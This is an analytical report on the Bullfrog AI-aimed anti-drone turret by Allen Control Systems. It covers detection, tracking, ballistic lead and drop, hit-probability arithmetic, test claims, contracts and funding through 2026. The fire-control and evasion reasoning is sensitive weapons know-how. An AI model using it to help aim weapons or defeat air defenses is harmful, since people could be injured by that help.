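US Navy veterans Luke Allen and Steve Simoni started ACS after selling Bbot, their restaurant technology company. Jeans writes in a Reuters profile of Simoni that the two met as Navy engineers and later moved to Silicon Valley, where several of their ventures failed. They started Bbot in 2019. Its first product, a robotic system that carried drinks to restaurant tables, sold poorly, so they switched to software for QR-code menus. The delivery company DoorDash bought Bbot for $125 million in 2022.

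Russia invaded Ukraine within days of the sale. *Silicon Valley startups are invading the military market* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Allen first designed virtual-reality software for training Ukrainian soldiers to use Javelin anti-tank weapons, then turned to drones. Soldiers were already shooting at drones with ordinary guns. Allen treated the difficulty of hitting one as a robotics problem and set out to build a turret that would aim using computer vision, software that picks objects out of camera images. Simoni provided early money and joined as chief executive at the start of 2024. Mike Wior, a third co-founder who had also worked in restaurant technology, took over as chief executive in 2025.

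The founders originally wanted an affordable way to stop the Shahed-136. They chose bullets because they expected attackers to find ways around everything else. Simoni argues in Stickney's *This Startup Wants to Shoot Down Military Drones the Old-Fashioned Way* that a fiber-optic cable defeats a jammer and a conductive coating can defeat a microwave weapon, but that a drone with enough armor to stop a rifle bullet would be too heavy to be useful. This argument is convincing for a quadcopter but less so for a Shahed, which is big enough to survive some hits without any armor.

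### Spotting a speck

On the M240 version, the cameras sit underneath the gun. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so the wider its view, the fewer pixels each object gets. If a camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 21 centimeters at 800 meters, and a quadcopter 35 centimeters across is less than two pixels wide. Zooming in to 6 degrees makes the drone about 17 pixels wide, enough to show some of its shape, but the camera then covers a tenth as much of the horizon and may be pointing the wrong way.

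More cameras help with this. The Defense Post's *Bullfrog Becomes Drone-Hunting Beast With New ‘Eye’ Upgrade* describes SearchCam, a separate ACS device with 16 cameras that finds and tracks drones, then directs the turret toward them. If the 16 cameras divided a full circle equally and each had 4,000 pixels across, the same quadcopter would be four or five pixels wide at 800 meters instead of two, which is still little detail.

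Software can often notice an object that small without identifying it. *EventRadar* (2026), a research paper on long-range drone detection, explains that a detector may still find a suspicious blob when it is too far away to show whether it is a drone. The paper also examines event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. These cameras react very quickly, but birds, moving clouds and vibration can produce signals that resemble a distant drone.

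Birds are a persistent problem because many are about the size of a small drone. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) calls telling the two apart a major challenge. Its method analyzes each image both whole and in enlarged pieces, which keeps small objects from being missed but takes more computing per image. It finished in the top three of a 2025 contest in distinguishing drones from birds. The contest was the eighth of its kind, so researchers evidently did not consider the problem solved.

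A clear sky is also the easiest background for spotting a drone. *LRDDv2* (2025), a collection of images for training and testing detection software, includes drones that nearly disappear against buildings, drones behind leaves and drones in glare. A low-flying attack drone may have trees or a hillside behind it for most of its flight.

Army Recognition's *US Turns to AI-Powered Bullfrog Turret to Address Growing Threat* describes the 2024 version of Bullfrog. It reports that ACS trained the software on millions of labeled images and that its false-negative rate, the share of drones it fails to recognize, is less than 2 percent. NextGen Defense later wrote that Bullfrog "reportedly misses fewer than 2 percent of targets", but the figure measures how often the software fails to recognize a drone, not how often the gun misses.

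Even as a claim about recognition, the 2 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing the drones' size and distance, the weather, and the rate of false alarms. Software that labeled every moving object a drone would have no false negatives, but it would also show birds to the operator as drones.

ACS supplements real training images with artificial ones. According to Stickney, the company places 3D models of drones in scenes built with Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, and varies the surroundings and weather. The computer that draws each scene already has the drone's exact position, so nobody has to label the image by hand. Defense Tech Signals, an industry newsletter, says this lets ACS retrain the software quickly when a new type of drone appears. The usual risk with artificial images is that the software does worse on real images with haze, dust and camera noise.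 The method isn't specific to drones, and ACS has confirmed that Bullfrog can also identify people.

### Following it and judging its distance

A single image gives the drone's direction but not its motion, so the software must identify the same object in successive images and measure how fast its direction changes. Rowlands (2025) writes in *Bullfrog by Allen Control Systems* that Bullfrog can do this for several drones at once.

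A gun does not need a fast motor to follow a distant drone. If a drone crosses in front of the gun at 30 meters a second, the gun has to turn only about 2 degrees a second when the drone is 800 meters away, and about 34 degrees a second when it is 50 meters away. An ordinary CROWS station can turn 90 degrees a second, according to Kongsberg's product sheet.

Bullfrog's turning speed matters more when it has to switch targets. Jeans reports that it can swivel 400 degrees in less than a second. CROWS needs at least two seconds to turn halfway around, and a drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 60 meters in that time. Bullfrog could probably make the same turn in about half a second, which is an advantage if drones arrive from opposite sides.

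Distance is harder to get from a camera. A quadcopter 35 centimeters wide at 400 meters takes up as much of the image as one 70 centimeters wide at 800. Software that recognizes the drone's model can calculate the distance from its known size, but recognition is least reliable when the drone is far away. *DroneDAR* (2026), a paper on estimating a drone's distance with one camera, says that visual cues fade rapidly with distance and calls the problem largely unexplored at long range.

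Two cameras side by side can measure distance by comparing their views, as a person's two eyes do. But if they are a meter apart, their lines of sight to a drone 800 meters away differ by only about 0.07 degrees, so a tiny error in either camera becomes a large error in distance. A laser rangefinder would be far more precise, but it sends out light that an enemy could detect. Trade publications call Bullfrog's sensors fully passive without explaining how the gun measures distance.

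L-MADIS already has a radar, which measures distance directly. Army Recognition reported that the 2024 version of Bullfrog can exchange target tracks with other companies' radars and command systems. Connecting the L-MADIS radar to Bullfrog would be an obvious step for the Marines, because the radar could give the turret the drone's direction as well as its distance.

### Aiming at empty air

The gun has to aim at the point where the bullet and the drone will meet. The bullet's flight time depends on the distance to that point, and the point depends on how far the drone travels during that time. A computer can start with a rough guess at the flight time, calculate the meeting point, use it to correct the flight time, and repeat until the answer stops changing. This takes a tiny fraction of a second.

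A 7.62 mm bullet takes about 1.5 seconds to travel 800 meters. It leaves the barrel at more than 800 meters a second, but air resistance slows it by more than half on the way. A drone flying across the line of fire at 30 meters a second moves about 45 meters in that time, so the gun has to aim that far ahead of it. If the same drone were flying straight at the gun, the gun could aim almost directly at it, and the bullet would hit it about 760 meters away.

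The bullet also falls roughly 9 meters over 800 meters, so the barrel has to point well above the meeting point. A steady crosswind of 5 meters a second pushes the bullet nearly 3 meters sideways. Defense Tech Signals says Bullfrog's software corrects for lead, wind and drop. The wind correction is only as accurate as the wind measurement, and the wind at the vehicle may differ from the wind over a valley half a kilometer away.

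A wrong distance would make the rest of the calculation wrong. If the software estimates that the drone is 700 meters away when it is at 800, the bullet will arrive more than a quarter of a second later than calculated, and the crossing drone will be about 8 meters past the aiming point.

Army Recognition also describes a "shot prediction capability", which estimates the chance of a hit before the gun fires. This could save ammunition, because the gun could hold fire until the drone comes closer. Any such estimate must assume how the drone will fly after the shot, and the simplest assumption is usually that it will keep flying as before.

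### Why an accurate turret can still miss

ACS claims that Bullfrog's turret can point the barrel to within one minute of angle of the chosen direction, according to Sengupta. A minute of angle is a sixtieth of a degree, or about 23 centimeters at 800 meters. The claim does not cover how the bullets scatter after they leave the barrel, or whether the software chose the right direction.

Bullets from a machine gun never all follow the same path, because the barrel vibrates and heats up, each shot jolts the mount, and cartridges differ slightly. Suppose the bullets of a burst spread evenly over a circle four minutes of angle across, which is an assumption and not a measurement of Bullfrog, and the target is a quadcopter 35 centimeters wide and 10 centimeters high. At 800 meters, the circle is 93 centimeters wide and the drone fills about 5 percent of it. With perfect aim, a one-second burst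 of 14 rounds would have about a 52 percent chance of hitting the drone at least once. At 400 meters, the drone fills about 20 percent of the circle, and the chance rises to 96 percent.

An aiming error of one minute of angle would move the circle by 23 centimeters at 800 meters, which would usually leave the drone inside it, so better motors would not help much. Some spread is even useful, because if all 14 bullets followed the same path, a small aiming error would make them all miss.

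A drone that swerves causes much larger errors. The last column below shows how far a quadcopter moves off its expected path if it starts to accelerate sideways at 5 meters per second squared just as the gun fires. It can do that by tilting about 27 degrees, which is not an extreme maneuver.

| Distance | Bullet's flight time | Travel of a drone at 30 m/s | One minute of angle | Shift from a swerve |
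|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.26 s | 8 m | 6 cm | 17 cm |
| 400 m | 0.58 s | 17 m | 12 cm | 84 cm |
| 800 m | 1.5 s | 45 m | 23 cm | 5.6 m |

If a drone turns after Bullfrog fires, then at 200 meters the bullets arrive before it has moved its own width, but at 800 meters they miss by more than 5 meters. No improvement to the turret can prevent that miss, because the bullets are already in the air. According to Stickney, Simoni told an interviewer that between detection and firing "there's not many places a drone can really move in that time period". That may well be true, but it leaves out the bullets' flight time. Bullfrog can re-aim and fire another burst, and a drone that swerves constantly takes longer to reach its target.

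ACS gives the M240 version a maximum effective range of 800 meters, which is also the M240's long-standing rating on a tripod against a single ground target. The company seems to have reused that rating, so it isn't a reliable guide to the distance at which Bullfrog usually hits drones. Half that distance is a more realistic guess for a small, maneuvering quadcopter, which would cover the last 400 meters in 20 seconds at 20 meters a second. A Shahed is much easier to hit at long range because it is about 2.5 meters across and normally flies a steady course.

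The vehicle can also add errors. Dillon Aero's *M134D-H (Hybrid 7.62 x 51mm)*, a product page from a maker of rapid-fire guns, lists movement of the platform, the gun and the target as the main sources of error and notes that these errors grow with range. An L-MADIS buggy is light, so it rocks on its suspension when the gun fires, and driving over rough ground is worse. The Army is also working on this problem, as well as ACS. *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army has successfully tested software that helps vehicle-mounted weapons hit drones while both are moving. If such software works well on weapon stations that the military already owns, the case for buying a new turret is weaker.

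Most of the bullets in these examples miss, even when the drone goes down. Stickney writes that users can block Bullfrog from firing in certain zones or at certain heights, so a unit could keep it from shooting toward a village. Simoni concedes in the same article that stray bullets make the gun a poor choice for protecting stadiums or airports.

### What cameras gain and lose

Cameras emit nothing, so a vehicle that relies on them can watch the sky for hours without revealing its position. L-MADIS gets only part of this advantage because its radar and jammer both transmit, and an enemy with the right receiver can often detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect anything. The crew could switch both off and rely on the cameras and the radio receiver, but would then have no radar to warn of a drone outside the cameras' view or to measure its distance.

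Ordinary cameras also need light. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) lists thermal cameras for finding drones at night and short-wave infrared cameras for both day and night. Both are passive too, though a small electric drone gives a thermal camera little heat to detect. Researchers are still assembling the data to train drone-detection software. *LRDDv3* (2026), for example, is a collection of long-range drone images that includes thermal data and distances.

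Neither kind of camera works well in thick fog or cloud, which radar can usually penetrate. This matters less against a quadcopter that its pilot steers by camera, because bad weather also grounds many small drones. It is a more serious problem against a Shahed, which navigates without a view of the ground and can fly through cloud.

### Four guns, and figures that disagree

ACS sells the turret and the software but not the gun (Mathews, 2025, *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*). It offers Bullfrog for four guns that the US military already uses. The figures below are the company's, as reported by Sengupta and Army Recognition's *U.S.'s Bullfrog Counter-UAS system wins South Korea-UAE orders*. "Last resort" refers to firing at an attacker that is about to reach the position, which ACS calls "final protective fires".

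| Version | Gun | Rounds per minute | Maximum effective range | Drones it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M240 | 7.62 mm machine gun | 850 | 800 m | Groups 1 to 3 |
| M2 | 12.7 mm heavy machine gun | 600 | 1,500 m | Group 3 and above, as a last resort |
| M230 | 30 mm automatic cannon | 200 | 800 to 1,500 m, depending on the ammunition | Groups 2 and 3; larger ones as a last resort |
| M134 | 7.62 mm six-barreled minigun | 2,000 to 6,000 | 800 m | Groups 1 and 2, including swarms; Group 3 as a last resort |

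ACS recommends the M134 against Group 3 drones only as a last resort, but presents the M240 as suitable for all three groups, even though both guns fire the same cartridge and the M134 fires at least twice as fast. The M240 is probably a last resort against Group 3 as well. A 7.62 mm bullet can bring down a large drone if it hits the engine or the warhead, but the Marines would be unwise to count on such a hit.

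The M240 also cannot fire 850 rounds a minute for long, because the barrel overheats. At 200 rounds a minute, its crew should change the barrel every two minutes. That rate still allows 14 one-second bursts a minute, which is plenty for a few drones. In a longer attack, somebody would have to leave cover to change the barrel and reload.

As of December 2025, only the M240 version had been fielded, according to Roaten in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*. ACS is also developing a laser dazzler, which overwhelms a drone's camera with light. Jeans describes it as a prototype. Rowlands says it can blind a camera temporarily at up to 2 kilometers and damage it at up to 1 kilometer. Since fiber-optic drones and many self-steering ones depend on their cameras, a dazzler might stop some drones that a jammer cannot, without any stray bullets.

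Bullfrog's range on L-MADIS is 800 meters. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, attributes the same distance, "nearly half a mile", to the company. Published ranges disagree mostly because writers have mixed up the versions. Rowlands gives "up to 1,500m" for a system that can carry either the M240 or the M2, but only the M2 reaches that far. Eric B also gives 1,500 meters, "depending on weapon configuration", in an article about the Marines' M240 version, and then lists the same number as the detection range.

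The published weights for Bullfrog are hard to reconcile. Army Recognition put the 2024 version at less than 400 pounds, which NextGen Defense later rounded to 400. In autumn 2025, Khomenko gave a weight of about 75 kilograms (165 pounds) in *US Marines Roll Out $10 AI Gun Turrets to Stop Shaheds*. By July 2026, the company's figure was 300 pounds.

Khomenko's figure of 165 pounds and Sampson's of 300 both exclude ammunition, and an M240 weighs only about 27 pounds, so neither the ammunition nor the gun explains the difference. ACS may have changed the hardware. It has evidently made several versions, since a photo caption in Roaten's July 2026 article refers to "Bullfrog v2.5". The figures may also count different parts. A presentation from NDIA, an American defense industry association, lists an older remotely controlled station at 279 pounds above the vehicle's roof and 372 pounds in total.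 The lower Bullfrog figure could likewise leave out the electronics and controls inside the vehicle.

The newest weight figure, 300 pounds without ammunition, is the safest to use for L-MADIS. At that weight, Bullfrog is about as heavy as the lightest CROWS, which Kongsberg lists at 135 kilograms (298 pounds) without the gun. A thousand belted rounds, enough for about 70 one-second bursts, would add roughly 70 pounds.

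## Bullfrog's tests, orders and funding, 2024 to 2026

ACS has been showing Bullfrog to the US military since at least August 2024, mostly at events where companies try out new equipment in front of officials. The military has published almost nothing about how the gun performed. Most of the results come from ACS press releases, and the only detailed outside account is by a Reuters reporter.

### Demonstrations in 2024 and 2025

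The Defense Department held the first of these events, T-REX 24-2 (Technology Readiness Experimentation), at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, from 19 to 26 August 2024. According to ACS's account in Defense and Munitions, Bullfrog shot down drones with an M240 "day after day", sometimes several in quick succession. ACS did not give the distances or the number of drones, hits or misses. It listed more than 30 visitors, including the Pentagon's head of research and representatives of the Marine Corps.

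ACS also claimed that Bullfrog was the Defense Department's only counter-drone system that could do everything from detecting a drone to defeating it by itself. That is doubtful, because the land-based version of Phalanx could already do this, and American troops had used it against drones in Iraq.

Bullfrog next took part in Project Convergence Capstone 5, an Army exercise for trying out new technology that ran from 26 February to 16 March 2025 at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. Allen Control Systems (ACS) reported that Bullfrog "neutralized" all seven drones that came within range during a breach scenario, probably an exercise in breaking through enemy obstacles. An Army captain, Allison Carlisle, ruled on each kill. That outside judgment makes this the best-supported of ACS's claims, although the captain's rulings reached the public only through ACS.

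In a military exercise, "adjudicating" often means deciding whether a simulated shot would have hit. ACS did not say whether Bullfrog fired live rounds at the seven drones. If it didn't, the trial tested how well the software finds and follows drones, but not how the bullets scatter or what happens when a drone swerves after the gun fires. ACS also did not say how far away the drones were, how they flew or how many others stayed out of range.

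The company said it would work on durability, switching between targets and performance in low light after the exercise. Companies rarely volunteer problems in a press release, so Bullfrog probably had some trouble with all three. Slow switching would matter most against a group of drones. Bullfrog's motors turn very quickly, so any delay more likely came from the software or the operator's approvals. Poor performance in low light would also be a serious limit, since an enemy can choose to attack at dusk.

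More than 40 soldiers from different specialties qualified on the system in under 30 minutes each, according to ACS, and the gun went from storage to ready in less than two minutes. A quadcopter can arrive within a minute of being spotted, so the crew would need to have the gun ready before an attack.

ACS next announced, in a statement carried by Defense and Munitions, that the Pentagon's counter-drone office had selected Bullfrog for its sixth demonstration. *C-sUAS demo innovates at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) describes the three-week event, held in Arizona in April 2025. The testers reproduced the radio noise of current war zones. They wanted to see weapons that could stop Group 3 drones, and gear that a soldier could carry for use against Groups 1 and 2. Bullfrog is too heavy to carry, so it presumably faced the larger drones, against which a 7.62 mm bullet is least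 effective.

Defense Daily's *Latest Counter-UAS Demo, This Time In Contested Environment* reports that eight companies showed nine systems, and that officials concluded no single system would be enough in most cases. Neither account gives results by company. Schauer says the office planned to invite the best performers to propose a prototype, and then to buy a few. No purchase of Bullfrog under this plan has become public. Bullfrog may have done poorly, or the office may not have reached that stage before the Pentagon replaced it that summer.

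In late summer 2025, ACS mounted Bullfrog on a pickup truck at a ranch in Austin and fired at drones in front of investors and Army and intelligence officials. Jeans reported for Reuters that one drone fell in flames after a burst of about six rounds. Later the gun jammed, and the drones flew toward it and left undamaged. Simoni said Bullfrog was in its "post-adolescent stage" and would be ready by the end of the year.

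Machine guns jam for ordinary reasons, such as a damaged cartridge or a twisted ammunition belt, so one jam is little evidence about Bullfrog's software. But a jam is more serious on a remote mount, because an L-MADIS crew would have to climb up to the gun as the drone approached. A gunner standing behind an M240 can often clear a jam in seconds.

### What seven hits out of seven can prove

A gun with a fairly ordinary hit rate can get a perfect score by luck if there are only seven targets. If Bullfrog stopped 80 percent of drones on average, it would still stop all seven about one time in five. At 59 percent, it would do so about one time in 40.

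That second figure is the lower end of the exact 95 percent confidence interval, the range of hit rates reasonably compatible with the result. The interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, so its lower end is the hit rate *p* for which *p*⁷ = 0.025, or about 0.59. The Fort Irwin result is good evidence that Bullfrog succeeds more often than it fails in conditions like those of the exercise, but the test was too small to determine whether it stops 60 percent of drones or 99 percent.

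A gun that stops each drone 59 percent of the time would stop all four drones in a group attack only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per drone, it would stop all four 96 percent of the time. ACS would need 36 kills in a row to show with the same confidence that Bullfrog stops more than 90 percent of drones.

Even 59 percent is probably too high, because the calculation treats the seven drones as independent tries. Drones in one exercise share the same wind, light and operator, and are often the same model, so seven of them provide less information than seven tested on different days. ACS also chose which results to publish, and it might not have issued a press release if Bullfrog had stopped only four of the seven.

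Counting only the drones "within range" could also raise the score. Leaving out drones that never came close is fair, but somebody has to set the range beforehand. Otherwise, a drone missed at 700 meters could later be counted as out of range.

### The false-negative rate

The Defense Post's *US Army Tests AI-Enabled Counter-Drone System on Abrams, Bradley* links the claimed false-negative rate of less than 2 percent to Bullfrog's passive detection, so the figure is about recognizing drones, not hitting them. ACS does not appear to have published the test behind it, so it isn't clear what the company counted. If it counted images, a camera that takes 30 a second would get another chance almost at once, though misses tend to come together because haze that hides a drone in one image will usually hide it in the next. If ACS counted whole flights, a 2 percent rate would mean that about one drone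 in 50 arrived without any warning from the software.

The claim also leaves out false alarms. Detection software typically gives each object a score and reports it as a drone if the score passes a threshold. If the maker lowers the threshold, the software will miss fewer drones but mistake more birds for drones.

Suppose Bullfrog's cameras see 10 drones and 1,000 birds in a day, and the software catches every drone but mistakes 1 percent of the birds for drones. The operator gets 20 alerts, half of them for birds. An operator who approves shots quickly will waste ammunition and send bullets over the countryside, while one who has come to expect birds may hesitate when a real drone appears.

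A useful claim would state the size of the test and give both the miss rate and the number of false alarms per hour for a drone of a given size, at a given distance, and in given light and weather. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 2 percent, Allen Control Systems (ACS) would need more than 180 drones in a row without a miss. It might not need to fly that many, because it has a test rig called Treillis, which it originally built to evaluate Bullfrog's tracking and aiming and now also offers to other companies. Results from a rig or from recorded images would be reliable only to the extent that the test conditions resembled a real sky.

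### Orders from other customers

Before the Marines selected Bullfrog in July 2026, ACS had announced agreements with several other customers.

| Date | Customer | What the agreement covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | US Special Operations Command | Bullfrog for boats | Not disclosed |
| October 2025 | US Army Applications Lab | Study and integration on combat vehicles | $1.5 million, plus options of up to $4.5 million |
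| November 2025 | Armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | Bullfrog, training, technical help and maintenance | Not disclosed |
| February 2026 | US Army, through the xTechOverwatch competition | Further development | $2 million |

Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025) reports that ManTech, an established defense contractor, will carry out the contract for the boats. It adds that special operations forces are often quick to try out and buy new technology. Their order is a sign of real interest but weaker evidence of performance than a large Navy purchase would be.

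The South Korean and Emirati contract may be the most commercially important of the four. Sengupta reported that it includes training and maintenance, which suggests that the two countries intend to keep using the guns. But ACS did not disclose how many they ordered, and neither country seems to have published a test result.

The Army contract pays for engineering work on what Allen Control Systems (ACS) calls five of the Army's "most deployed combat vehicles". In a rare customer comment, included in ACS's announcement, the Army's project lead, Major Colby Burkhart, said that the work would get the technology to soldiers quickly and help the Army make "informed decisions" about defenses against cheap drones. He did not comment on how well Bullfrog shoots. The Army had earlier told Reuters that the purpose was to "evaluate the potential" for fitting Bullfrog to its vehicles, which is not an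 endorsement either.

xTechOverwatch was an Army competition for autonomous vehicles and related technology. ACS says it beat dozens of entrants after a "rigorous evaluation of real-world performance", but gives no scores. It calls itself "a winner", so there may have been several. The prize money comes from a federal program that pays small companies for research and development, and the "Direct to Phase II" award lets ACS skip the usual first-stage study.

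The two Army awards total $3.5 million, excluding options. Jeans reported that ACS was selling Bullfrogs for around $350,000 each, so that amount would buy about ten.

### Army trials without published results

On 30 October 2025 ACS announced that the Army was trying Bullfrog on the Abrams tank and the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry. The Defense Post describes a photo from Simoni of the turret on a Bradley. ACS did not announce a production contract, so Army Recognition concluded that the work was still an evaluation or a quick prototype. It also treated live-fire trials as a test Bullfrog had yet to pass.

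The Abrams and Bradley may be among the five vehicles in the Army contract, but Wior told Roaten in December 2025 that the company was not allowed to name the five vehicles. He said the Army would first study all five, then choose at least two, and that soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division would take part in a "big" live test in October 2026.

The division held its own live-fire counter-drone exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, from 7 to 9 April 2026. The U.S. Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system* (2026) describes how a sensor on one vehicle identified a hostile drone and sent a firing order to an autonomous weapon on another. The Army center working on the Bullfrog contract helped run the exercise. The article names a small missile made by Perseus Defense, but doesn't mention Bullfrog or identify the weapon that received the order. An official from the center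 said some of the systems were "more mature than others".

As of early December 2026, neither the Army nor ACS appears to have reported on the October test. It may have been postponed, or the Army may have held it without publishing anything. Results from a live test by ordinary soldiers on combat vehicles would be much more informative than those from a company demonstration.

According to the caption of an Army photo in Roaten's July 2026 article, ACS also conducted an operational assessment of a newer version, Bullfrog v2.5, for the Army at an undisclosed location. The caption seems to be the only public mention of the assessment, and it gives no date, targets or result. In the Pentagon purchasing process that Schauer describes, operational assessments follow demonstrations and help officials decide whether to buy a system in quantity, so Bullfrog may have moved beyond demonstrations with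 the Army.

### The investors

Investors have put far more money into ACS than its disclosed orders are worth. In March 2025, when Mathews was still describing Bullfrog as a prototype, the company raised $30 million. Craft Ventures, a firm co-founded by President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, led the round, which brought ACS's total funding to about $40 million.

ACS then raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2.2 billion, in a round led by Smash Capital. It announced the round after the Army prize in February 2026 and before the Marines' selection in July. The valuation includes the new money, so the round's investors received about 9 percent of the company.

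ACS would have to sell about 6,300 Bullfrogs at $350,000 each to take in $2.2 billion. Its investors are evidently betting on much larger orders than any ACS has announced, and the company is preparing for them. It tripled its space in Austin to more than 57,000 square feet, then announced a new 191,000-square-foot factory there.

Investors may have seen test data that the public has not, so their confidence is some evidence. But they also profit if a company attracts attention before its product is finished. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies militarization, told Jeans that the usual startup approach is to "get a prototype out there and try to rack up the hype", and warned that a weapon's failure could be catastrophic.

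### "Deployed" and "validated"

In a July 2026 statement reported by Unmanned Airspace, the company described Bullfrog as "already deployed" with the US Army and Navy and "validated through" Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), the Pentagon body that speeds up the purchase of counter-drone equipment. Sampson restated this as fact, writing that the Army and Navy already use Bullfrog and that JIATF 401 has "approved" it. No official source clearly supports either claim.

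"Deployed" could mean that a unit has taken Bullfrog on a mission, or only that some soldiers have one to try out. ACS did not name a unit or place, or say how many guns were deployed. Its known Army awards are for integration and development. The Navy part of the claim may refer to the special operations boats, since Navy sailors crew many of them. Troops probably have some Bullfrogs, but there is no public evidence that one has shot down an enemy drone.

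The Pentagon set up JIATF 401 in August 2025 to bring its counter-drone work together, and the task force runs an online marketplace where military units and other government agencies can order equipment. Defense Daily's *Counter-Drone Marketplace Operational With Over 1,600 Items, DoD Says* covers its opening in early 2026. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes the products as "validated". That term is hard to interpret, because the department said at the opening that it still planned to add performance data. The first buyers ordered radars, other sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons meant to cause little damage to their surroundings, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

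ACS may mean only that Bullfrog is in this catalog. If so, the claim is fair but modest, because the catalog also lists more than 1,600 other items and components. The official announcements about the marketplace do not mention Bullfrog.

ACS could also mean that the task force has tested the gun. Scher (2026), an Army officer with the task force, writes in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* that JIATF 401's testing standards were first used at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026. A team measured the performance of more than 20 systems with instruments and collected the opinions of the soldiers who used them. Scher does not list the systems. If Bullfrog was one of them, JIATF 401 has much better evidence than ACS has published. Any earlier validation of Bullfrog by the task force would not have used those standards.

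The task force shares its Flytrap measurements with all the military services, so the Marine Corps could have seen any unpublished data on Bullfrog before it announced its choice two months later.

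## The selection of July 2026 and what followed

The seller, Allen Control Systems, announced the selection on Monday, 20 July 2026. Its statement identified the program as Ground Based Air Defense (GBAD) and the contract as a prototype Other Transaction Agreement (OTA), but gave no price, number of turrets, delivery date or test that the gun would have to pass. It quoted the company's chief executive, Mike Wior, but nobody from the Marine Corps.

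### Where the $6.2 million comes from

The price first appeared in Breaking Defense, which reported an "initial value" of roughly $6.2 million and attributed it to ACS. Roaten wrote in Janes that the amount was undisclosed and that the company had not answered questions before publication. Both reports could be accurate if ACS left the figure out of its statement but gave it to Breaking Defense. Eric B's article also gives $6.2 million but names no source, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

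The word "initial" suggests that the sum could grow, but ACS has not published a ceiling. This is already the largest Bullfrog award whose value is public. The Army's Bullfrog contract for combat vehicles would be worth $6 million if the Army used every option.

Roaten also found it unclear which of the four guns the Marines had chosen. The text of ACS's statement does not name the gun, but Military Times noted that the statement linked to the company's page for the M240 version, and Breaking Defense names the M240. The Marines very likely chose the M240, though all of this evidence comes from ACS.

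At about $350,000 each, the price Reuters reported in 2025, $6.2 million would buy 17 turrets. The Marines must also pay to fit the turret to a light buggy, connect it to the other equipment and test it, so the actual number is probably much smaller. The Marine Corps planned to buy 21 L-MADIS systems in total and would have little reason to equip most of them before the trials.

### What the agreement commits the Marines to

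A prototype OTA does not oblige the Marines to buy anything beyond the prototype. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for government purchases, doesn't apply, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes this as starting from a "blank sheet of paper".

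Congress created this route partly to attract companies that find ordinary defense contracts too slow or burdensome. The Pentagon can use it if at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor plays a significant part, and ACS probably meets that condition by itself.

The agreement could be worth far more to ACS than $6.2 million because it could lead to a production contract. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* allows the Pentagon to give the same company that contract without another competition if it chose the company for the prototype through competitive procedures and the company completed the prototype successfully. The Pentagon can do this even if it never mentioned production when it invited proposals.

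Neither ACS nor the news reports describe a competition for the L-MADIS award. The law requires one "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows exceptions. If the Marines chose ACS without competitive procedures, they could still buy Bullfrog later, but they couldn't use this shortcut.

Success is also hard for outsiders to judge because the Marines have not published the test criteria. A similar purchase gives some idea of what they might be. In *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for anti-drone guns by 15 May 2026. A new weapon station had to hit a Group 1 drone crossing at 7 meters a second, 50 to 200 meters away. It also had to turn through a full circle, point straight up and engage several targets.

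That is a fairly easy shot, because a drone at 7 meters a second moves at a cyclist's pace and, at a range of 200 meters, travels less than 2 meters while the bullet is in the air. The office also did not specify how often the gun had to hit. If the Marines set a similar test, Bullfrog could pass it without showing much about how it performs at the 800 meters ACS advertises. Nothing indicates that the L-MADIS award came through this call, which closed only two months before ACS's announcement.

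The same call included a request for software to let the existing CROWS weapon station recognize and track drones. If ACS received a production award without competition, it would not have to beat an upgraded CROWS.

It is unclear how often prototypes lead to production. GAO reports that the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal year 2024 and $2 billion to production OTAs. These sums don't give a success rate, because a successful prototype can also lead to a standard contract, and the Pentagon did not systematically track such cases. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, ten were due to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said these contracts let them see a company's costs more clearly and reduced the risk of overpaying.

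A large production award can also go wrong. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. After hardware and software problems delayed the headsets, the Army scaled back the program and planned a new competition.

At $6.2 million, the agreement may at least be open to auditors. A prototype OTA worth more than $5 million must normally include a clause that lets the head of GAO examine the company's records until three years after the final payment. Exceptions include companies that have had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year. The Pentagon can also waive the clause if it explains its reasons to Congress beforehand. Whether the L-MADIS agreement contains the clause is not public.

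### The price argument and the war with Iran

ACS's main selling point is price. In its July statement, the company said that armed forces had relied on "million-dollar missiles" to stop cheap drones, and that Bullfrog could stop them for a fraction of the cost of the cheapest interceptors.

The American war with Iran made this argument much more persuasive. Military Times reports that Iran's Shahed drones can cost around $35,000, while some of the interceptors that American forces used against them cost around $4 million. At those prices, the defender spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker on each drone, even if every missile hits.

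The $4 million figure looks about right for the newest Patriot missile, the PAC-3 MSE. According to Army Recognition, the Army requested $12.2 billion for 2,798 of them in fiscal year 2027, or about $4.4 million each. In the same week as the Bullfrog selection, Lockheed Martin announced a Patriot interceptor priced at less than half as much as other multimillion-dollar interceptors. Even at just under $2 million, one missile would cost more than 50 Shaheds.

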